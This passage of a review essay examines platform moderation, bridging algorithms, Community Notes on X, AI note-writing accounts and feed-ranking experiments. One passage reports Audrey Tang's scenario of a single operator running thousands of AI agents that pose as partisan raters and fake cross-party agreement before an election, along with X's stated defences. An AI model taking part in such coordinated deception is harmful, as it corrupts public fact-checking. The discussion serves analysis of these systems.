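Removal also has drawbacks for everyone else. Habibi and colleagues measured one of them in a representative sample of 5 million American political tweets. They represented each tweet as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for tweets with similar meanings. They then deleted the toxic tweets and calculated how much the collection had changed in its average meaning and range of meanings. Deleting tweets above a common toxicity threshold (0.8 out of 1) changed the collection about as much as deleting 4 randomly chosen topics out of 67. Deleting tweets at random had no such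 effect.

Some of this distortion could come from the loss of rude words alone. The researchers adjusted the numbers to remove the effect of toxicity, and the distortion remained. Evidently people discuss some subjects more angrily than others, so a platform that removes angry content also removes some of the discussion of those subjects. This supports de Keulenaar's claim about excluding public debate better than her own Dutch figures do. But as the researchers point out, the measure treats all content as equal, and some of what is removed may be no loss.

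They also had a language model rewrite toxic tweets. In one, an obscenity aimed at more than 60 million voters became "I strongly disagree with you." Rewriting lowered toxicity and distorted the content less than deletion did. A platform that rewrote posts without asking would be attributing to people things they never wrote, so suggesting a rewrite before posting seems more acceptable.

Bao and Liu describe another possible drawback of removal. Suppose 70% of a platform's users oppose immigration and 30% support it. A polite post in favour of immigration reaches 100 people, 70 of them opponents. The platform then deletes toxic posts from both sides, and the polite post fills some of the space they leave and reaches 150 people, 105 of them opponents. Its author now faces 60 more opponents than allies, up from 40. If readers care more about which side an author is on than about tone, the author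 can expect a worse reception and may stop posting. Authors on the majority side gain from the same change.

A politically neutral rule could therefore silence a minority. This result is theoretical and depends on a user base that is both lopsided and strongly polarised. In the model, personalised feeds protect minority authors, but they also narrow those authors' reach and can revive toxicity within each group.

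### Agreement and truth

De Keulenaar writes that users could reach a temporary consensus on matters such as "the factuality of a piece of content". Consensus makes sense for norms, which depend on what people accept, but facts do not. The number of people who slept outside the Ter Apel centre on a given night is the same whatever anyone in Groningen thinks about immigration. Nearly everyone on one side might like a note with the correct number while hardly anyone on the other does, and the note might then lose to a vague one that both sides accept.

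*Prosocial Media* has the same problem, because Weyl and colleagues borrow the principle that news is what a diverse society can agree on. By that definition, a true report that half the country rejects is opinion. Balancing can make things worse by making a false claim seem more credible. In Brazil in 2022, a label saying "Brazilians are debating" on a post claiming the election was stolen would have accurately described public opinion, but it would also have helped the people who wanted a coup.

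The best defence of these labels is that they describe who believes something and leave open whether it is true. A label could correct a false consensus, which Weyl and colleagues partly blame for the spread of misinformation, without anyone ruling on the facts. This defence is plausible for a fringe belief but fails for a falsehood that millions of people share, since the label would show them that many others agree.

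Defenders can also say that authorities get facts wrong, as disagreements among health bodies during the pandemic showed. That is a reason to keep official claims open to challenge, but it does not make agreement between political opponents a better guide to the truth. A different model appears in Rogers's volume, where Daniel Jurg, Salvatore Romano and Bernhard Rieder found that YouTube searches about the European Parliament elections mostly returned established news organisations and public broadcasters. Rogers suggests that other platforms could do the same. YouTube still has to adjudicate which sources deserve trust, but it can at least base the decision on their record.

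Habibi and colleagues also refuse to judge moderation by how many people support it, because majorities have often used broad agreement to suppress minority opinions. Bridging is safer for minorities than a simple majority vote because it also requires approval from the other side, but it doesn't help someone whom both sides think is wrong. Consensus seems a reasonable way to decide what a platform should tolerate, but corrections on points with good evidence should not have to wait for it.

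### Conflict and exclusion

Some political theorists object to the search for consensus. Chantal Mouffe, the best known of them, argues that democracies contain conflicts that discussion cannot resolve. She thinks democratic institutions should let people pursue these conflicts as adversaries who accept each other's right to compete. She calls this "agonistic" conflict and contrasts it with "antagonistic" conflict, in which people treat opponents as enemies to destroy.

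Appelman's law dissertation, *Contesting online exclusion* (2025), applies this tradition to European rules on content moderation. Platforms exclude marginalised groups more than others, and Appelman asks how much room EU law gives people to contest and renegotiate that treatment. Appelman thinks reforms should come from work that puts the people subject to exclusion at the centre.

Appelman writes about the law, so applying the argument to bridging is an inference. In the earlier example, both Dutch groups could accept that the Ter Apel centre should not take in more people than it has beds. An asylum seeker whom the centre turns away at night might strongly disagree, but is probably not among the voters. The software would then report common ground, while the data would leave out the disagreement that matters most. An agonist would also worry about calling this result a consensus, because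 the word makes later objections look unreasonable.

The best reply is an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which relies on Mouffe. It argues that platforms should reward constructive conflict rather than suppress conflict or decide who is right. It separates disagreement about issues, which can be healthy, from dislike of the people on the other side, which raises the risk of violence. On this view, the problem is ranking by comments, shares and time spent, which pushes people towards divisive language even when they would prefer to avoid it. The essay proposes that platforms stop using those signals in sensitive settings and promote posts that cut across divides. It accepts that moderation may be necessary at the violent peak of a conflict.

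This is a good answer to the charge that bridging tries to abolish conflict, especially if a platform also uses balancing. Mouffe wants citizens to have "a choice between real alternatives", which they would get from balancing but not from bridging alone.

The reply is weaker on exclusion, because someone still has to decide who counts as a party to the conflict. Weyl and colleagues want to give small groups more weight than their numbers would, but a platform can only do that for groups it has identified. De Keulenaar's public forum could do better if its organisers invited the people under discussion, including those without an account or a vote. She asks for "informed publics" at her workshops, but that does not guarantee that those people would be invited.

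### Who controls the system

Under any of these proposals, somebody has to decide which communities exist, and on a commercial platform that will usually be the company. Weyl and colleagues list as an open question whether software can identify communities accurately enough, at scale and with proper privacy. They think religious and ethnic communities should count because they matter socially, but religion and ethnicity are legally protected attributes in many countries. They know of no hard legal barrier if users give informed consent, but they expect that some versions of the design might need a change in the law.

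Payment creates another imbalance, because a new or poor community often cannot afford to pay. Weyl and colleagues accept this and suggest that platforms support such groups early on, much as the maker of an operating system helps developers before there are many applications. That gives a platform a reason to help groups that may pay later, but it offers little to asylum seekers in Ter Apel, who will probably never be good customers. The design also relies on members having a reputation within their community. Weyl and colleagues admit that this puts newcomers at a disadvantage and suggest redistributing some of that reputation.

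Organised groups could try to manipulate whatever signal the platform uses. Bao and Liu warn that if platforms rely on users to flag toxic posts, a dominant group can flag posts that are merely unpopular. The thumbs-down button in *Prosocial Media* would be open to similar abuse, since a coordinated group could make a widely liked post look divisive. Weyl and colleagues argue that people have less reason to lobby moderators when communities set their own rules, because no moderator then controls the whole platform. This is a fair point about removal rules, but it helps less with the ranking of a shared feed, where groups would still have reason to cheat for a high bridging score.

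In a section headed "The elephant in the room", De Keulenaar herself asks whether consensus-building can be an effective counterweight on platforms that still depend on attention. She points out that Community Notes appear alongside toxic posts that have no note. She thinks the more critical question is what the designers of Community Notes mean by consensus. Political scientists describe consensus-building as complex, contradictory and sometimes endless, and she calls the algorithm "a simplistic reduction". The publicly funded workshops she recommends might improve the algorithm but would not change how X makes money.

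Removal similarly depends on owners and investors. After Charlottesville, PayPal suspended white nationalist accounts, and in 2018 it suspended anti-fascist ones under the same policy. In October 2022 it banned users from promoting misinformation. Musk and a former PayPal president joined a campaign against the rule, the share price dipped and the company withdrew it. The Social Science Research Council essay concludes that the internet needs public and cooperative ownership, a much larger change than anything de Keulenaar proposes. Short of that, under her idea of a legal duty, an owner at least could not drop the obligation because the share price fell.

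Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether communities would see enough benefit to keep paying, or whether users would put in the effort, given that only a small minority use most of the controls that platforms already offer. A feed built around many overlapping communities might also disorient people. The design would be hard to test by experiment, because a proper test needs one group that uses it and another that it does not affect, and on a social network the two groups talk to each other.

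## What Community Notes and ranking experiments show

### Agreement on the hardest topics

De Keulenaar suspected that Community Notes would struggle with the most divisive subjects, and she examined this in her chapter in Rogers using Dutch notes. X's public data does not show where a note comes from, so she used language as a stand-in for location, which excluded notes that Dutch users wrote in English. Language-detection software found 9,756 notes in Dutch. A language model sorted the posts with these notes by topic and the accounts that posted them by type, and she checked the results by hand. She dropped posts about Belgium and other subjects outside the Netherlands, which left 6,430 notes on 4,718 posts.

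The wars in Ukraine and Gaza and domestic tensions over Gaza accounted for 836 of the posts, Dutch politics for 623 and immigration for 367. Most notes still needed more ratings, especially those on war, migration and Dutch politics. The notes that counted as helpful mostly dealt with conspiracy theories.

De Keulenaar's percentages are hard to interpret because she weighted them. Notes awaiting ratings would otherwise have dominated her charts, so she gave more weight to posts whose notes had a rarer status. To calculate each post's weight, she divided the size of the largest status group by the size of the post's own group and raised the result to the power of 0.75. If 5,000 posts had notes awaiting ratings and 400 had helpful ones, each post with a helpful note would count about 6.6 times as much as each of the others, and the helpful share would be 35% instead of 7%. Her charts can therefore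 show which topics do better than others, but not what share of notes X published.

The share of notes rated "helpful" is low everywhere. In the updated version of their 2025 paper, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford analyse the 2,750,917 notes that users had written by 1 June 2026. About 9.4% had the status "helpful" and 87.1% needed more ratings. The helpful share has mostly been falling since May 2024.

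A note can be held back because too few people rated it or because only one side liked it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 evaluation by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, counts both cases among notes written by AI accounts, which X began to admit in 2025. Of roughly 22,500 such notes that needed more ratings, 7,040 had received too little attention. A filter that detects sharply one-sided support had blocked the rest. If human notes are similar, more raters would release only a minority of them, unless the new raters came from the missing side.

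Some topics bridge much more easily than others. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) compared published notes near the middle of the viewpoint spectrum with those far from it. Words such as "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a free handout of cryptocurrency) were typical of notes near the middle. Words typical of the more partisan notes included the name of the Serbian president, Aleksandar Vučić, and the French word for climate. Note writers also tend to favor their own side. Their notes leaned the same way they did 71.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

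X's scoring of contributors may add to the problem. A contributor's "Rating Impact" rises when their rating matches a note's final status, which makes divisive notes risky to rate. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that after X introduced this score, notes on controversial topics were less likely to reach "helpful" status than notes on other topics.

A post about Ter Apel is therefore a poor candidate for a note. A fake cryptocurrency giveaway is a good one, but hardly anyone would object if X deleted it. Community Notes contributors agree most easily on posts whose removal would be least controversial, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the system can replace removal for contested speech.

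### What a visible note does

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. The result is encouraging, though it covers only one subject.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured how notes affect a post's spread. They followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. For each of these, the researchers combined several posts without a visible note into an artificial comparison post that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the difference in spread between the two over the next 48 hours. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

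| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The second column is smaller because notes arrive late. The figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened by then.

Jay Baxter, who helped build Community Notes, described its effects more favorably in a conversation that TED (2026) published. He showed a post whose views stopped growing once it had a note, and called it typical. His claim that reposts fall by about half fits the study, but his claim about views doesn't. On average, posts with notes still received more than 85% of the further views they would otherwise have had. Removing the posts when the notes appeared would have prevented all of those views, but people who saw a post with a note also saw the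 correction.

The effect of the whole programme is smaller than the effect of a visible note, since only 16.9% of the posts in the study received one. If those posts would otherwise have had an average number of reposts, notes prevented about 2% of all reposts of the posts that somebody had tried to correct (16.9% of 11.6%). This rough calculation leaves out other ways the programme could work. Authors are more likely to delete a post after it gets a note, and X no longer lets posts with notes earn money, which may discourage people from writing such posts.

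Notes have the largest effect on posts that are still new, so speed would help. In *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) give an average delay of 15.5 hours, which they attribute to the requirement that people with opposing views agree. In the R Street Institute's figures for September 2025 to March 2026, half of the notes that reached a verdict did so within about six hours, but one in ten took nearly two days. These times are measured from when someone writes the note, which may be long after the post. X tries to make up for the delay by reusing notes on matching images, videos and links, and by notifying people who engaged with a post before its note appeared.

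Labels from professional fact-checkers also work, even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports on an experiment by Cameron Martel and David Rand with over 14,000 Americans. Warning labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing still fell by more than 16%. So an authority's ruling can change behaviour without prior agreement, at least when it labels a post rather than removing it.

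A second study by Martel and colleagues is more helpful to de Keulenaar's argument. Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people, but they could see a "jury" of ordinary people as at least as legitimate as the experts if it was large, had equal numbers from each political side and had consulted together. Raters on X don't meet the last condition because they vote separately, but a public forum of the kind de Keulenaar proposes could meet it.

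### Volunteers, fact-checkers and manipulation

Community Notes depends on volunteers. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, about 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month, and about 605,000 write or rate notes, while Wikipedia has more than 250,000 active editors a month. The top 1% of note writers have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024. The share of new writers still writing notes a year later fell from 40% for those who started in the second half of 2023 to 31% for those who started in the second half of 2024.

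The researchers found no clear sign that having a first note published made newcomers more likely to write again. They compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the threshold for publication with those whose first note scored just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Most authors rarely see their work published, and discouragement seems an obvious reason for them to stop writing, but publishing more notes might not keep more of them.

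Augenstein and colleagues point out that checking a claim can mean finding witnesses or calling experts, and that volunteers tend to reuse what professional fact-checkers have already published. In one study they cite, the crowd was faster than the experts in less than 6% of cases. They call the choice between notes and fact-checkers a false dichotomy.

This makes Meta's decision in January 2025 to replace its fact-checking partners with notes look risky. If other platforms did the same and fact-checkers lost the income from these partnerships, volunteers would have less to cite. Meta also used to stop its algorithms from promoting posts that fact-checkers had labelled false or misleading, but a note had no such effect when Augenstein and colleagues wrote in May 2025. X's results may not carry over to Facebook or Instagram, because people use those sites differently and Meta sets its own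 thresholds.

Organised groups could try to get a false note published or to block a true one. Blocking is easier, because a group on one side only has to withhold its approval. In the TED conversation, Audrey Tang described to Baxter a more sophisticated attack, in which one person might run 5,000 AI agents, some posing as left-wing and others as right-wing. The agents would behave normally until an election and then fake agreement.

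Baxter replied that X asks raters for a verified phone number, may count raters with near-identical habits as one person, and compares volunteers' ratings with those of randomly chosen raters. He also said wrong notes attract attention and soon get voted down. These defences are sensible, but Baxter gave no figures on how well they work against an attack like Tang's.

### AI writers and chatbots

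X now lets outside developers run AI accounts that write notes, which people then rate like any other note. The R Street Institute examined the first seven months. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes in the data, or 7.4%. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

| Topic | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
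| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |

AI accounts can only write notes on posts they consider misleading, while 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading. This difference explains little of the gap, since the human rate would rise only to 10.8% even if X had published none of those notes. A more serious problem is that the AI accounts may have chosen easier posts. The comparison is observational, so it can't show how AI and human notes on the same post would compare.

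Raters found the AI notes less argumentative and better sourced, which should help a note gain support from both sides. Their main complaint was that a note was unnecessary, and some AI accounts corrected jokes. Gains on divisive subjects were limited, since about 84% of the AI notes on politics still did not appear.

AI could also concentrate power over notes. The 24 accounts already produced 13.9% of all published notes, and nobody outside X knows who runs most of them or which models they use. Requiring agreement limits open partisanship, but an operator could still choose which politicians to correct.

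X has since begun to combine AI and human authors. When users request a note, an AI drafts it, people rate the draft and suggest changes, and the AI writes a new version. In an example at TED, the AI dated a video to 2017 and users pointed out that it came from Ukraine in 2022. Keith Coleman, who founded the programme, said that the number of notes showing on X had doubled in four months, but he did not say how much of the increase was due to AI. Baxter described training a model to write notes that simulated raters from opposing sides would find helpful. If this training goes too far, the model might write what both sides like to hear, so human raters would still need to check its sources.

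Many people skip notes and ask a chatbot. Glauser describes a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that compared Community Notes with answers from Perplexity and Grok, the chatbot on X. The chatbots mostly agreed with the notes, but they rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts marked misleading in notes. Either side could be wrong there, and newer models may do better. The researchers also found that note submissions fell substantially when Grok began answering users on X in March 2025. The timing suggests that people saw Grok as a substitute for notes, though other things could have caused the drop.

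If so, users are going back to something like adjudication. A chatbot gives a verdict without waiting for opponents to agree, and a private company decides how it is trained. It is much faster than a note and will at least answer on a contested topic. De Keulenaar's objection to platforms as accidental authorities would also apply to chatbots.

### Changing the whole feed

Ranking affects everything people see, not just the small number of posts that get notes. Several large experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election changed feeds in simple ways, such as showing posts chronologically or showing fewer from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation. Newer experiments that use language models to pick out particular kinds of post have found small effects.

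Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested demotion in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users ran a browser extension for ten days. After three days, the extension began to reorder some participants' feeds. The researchers used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence.

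People who saw far fewer of these hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group. A separate group who saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group. Participants who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment shows that demotion can reduce hostility a little, at least for a week.

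Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging itself over a much longer period. Their analysis covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person's browser showed either the normal feeds or feeds changed by one of five algorithms. The outcome was affective polarisation, or how much better people feel about their own party than about the other one.

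| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | Not significant |
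| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo roughly two and a half years of its long-term growth in the United States. Trust in other people rose slightly, but empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

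Neither of the two clear successes relied on agreement alone. One demoted toxic posts, and the other used expert ratings to decide which news sources were credible. This fits de Keulenaar's position that consensus-building should complement other moderation better than it fits the idea that bridging can replace it. But the data doesn't quite show that bridging works only together with demotion, because the two Uprank Bridging algorithms did not differ significantly from each other, and all five estimates pointed towards less polarisation.

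Diverse Approval, which *Prosocial Media* co-author Luke Thorburn helped build, comes closest to the rule behind Community Notes. It used a language model's guesses about what an average Republican and an average Democrat would like, and the team did not systematically check those guesses. Its weak result may be due more to the guesses than to bridging.

The experiment offers some support for the business case that Weyl and his co-authors make. Across the five algorithms, people spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, but 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit. Diverse Approval reduced time on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people posting would then have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but their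 design could not test it. The experiment also excluded phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

Participants also saw no label showing who agreed with what, so the experiment did not test the argument about common knowledge. A pilot on X comes closer by marking some posts as "liked by people from different perspectives". Coleman told TED that such posts turn up even on immigration. The mark is a much simpler version of a social provenance label because it does not name the communities involved.

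Neither experiment directly compares bridging with removal. Stray and colleagues took some political posts out of participants' feeds, but the posts stayed on the platform and their authors lost nothing. A comparison that tested de Keulenaar's case would also have to measure whether people see the rules as legitimate and whether those who lose out move elsewhere.
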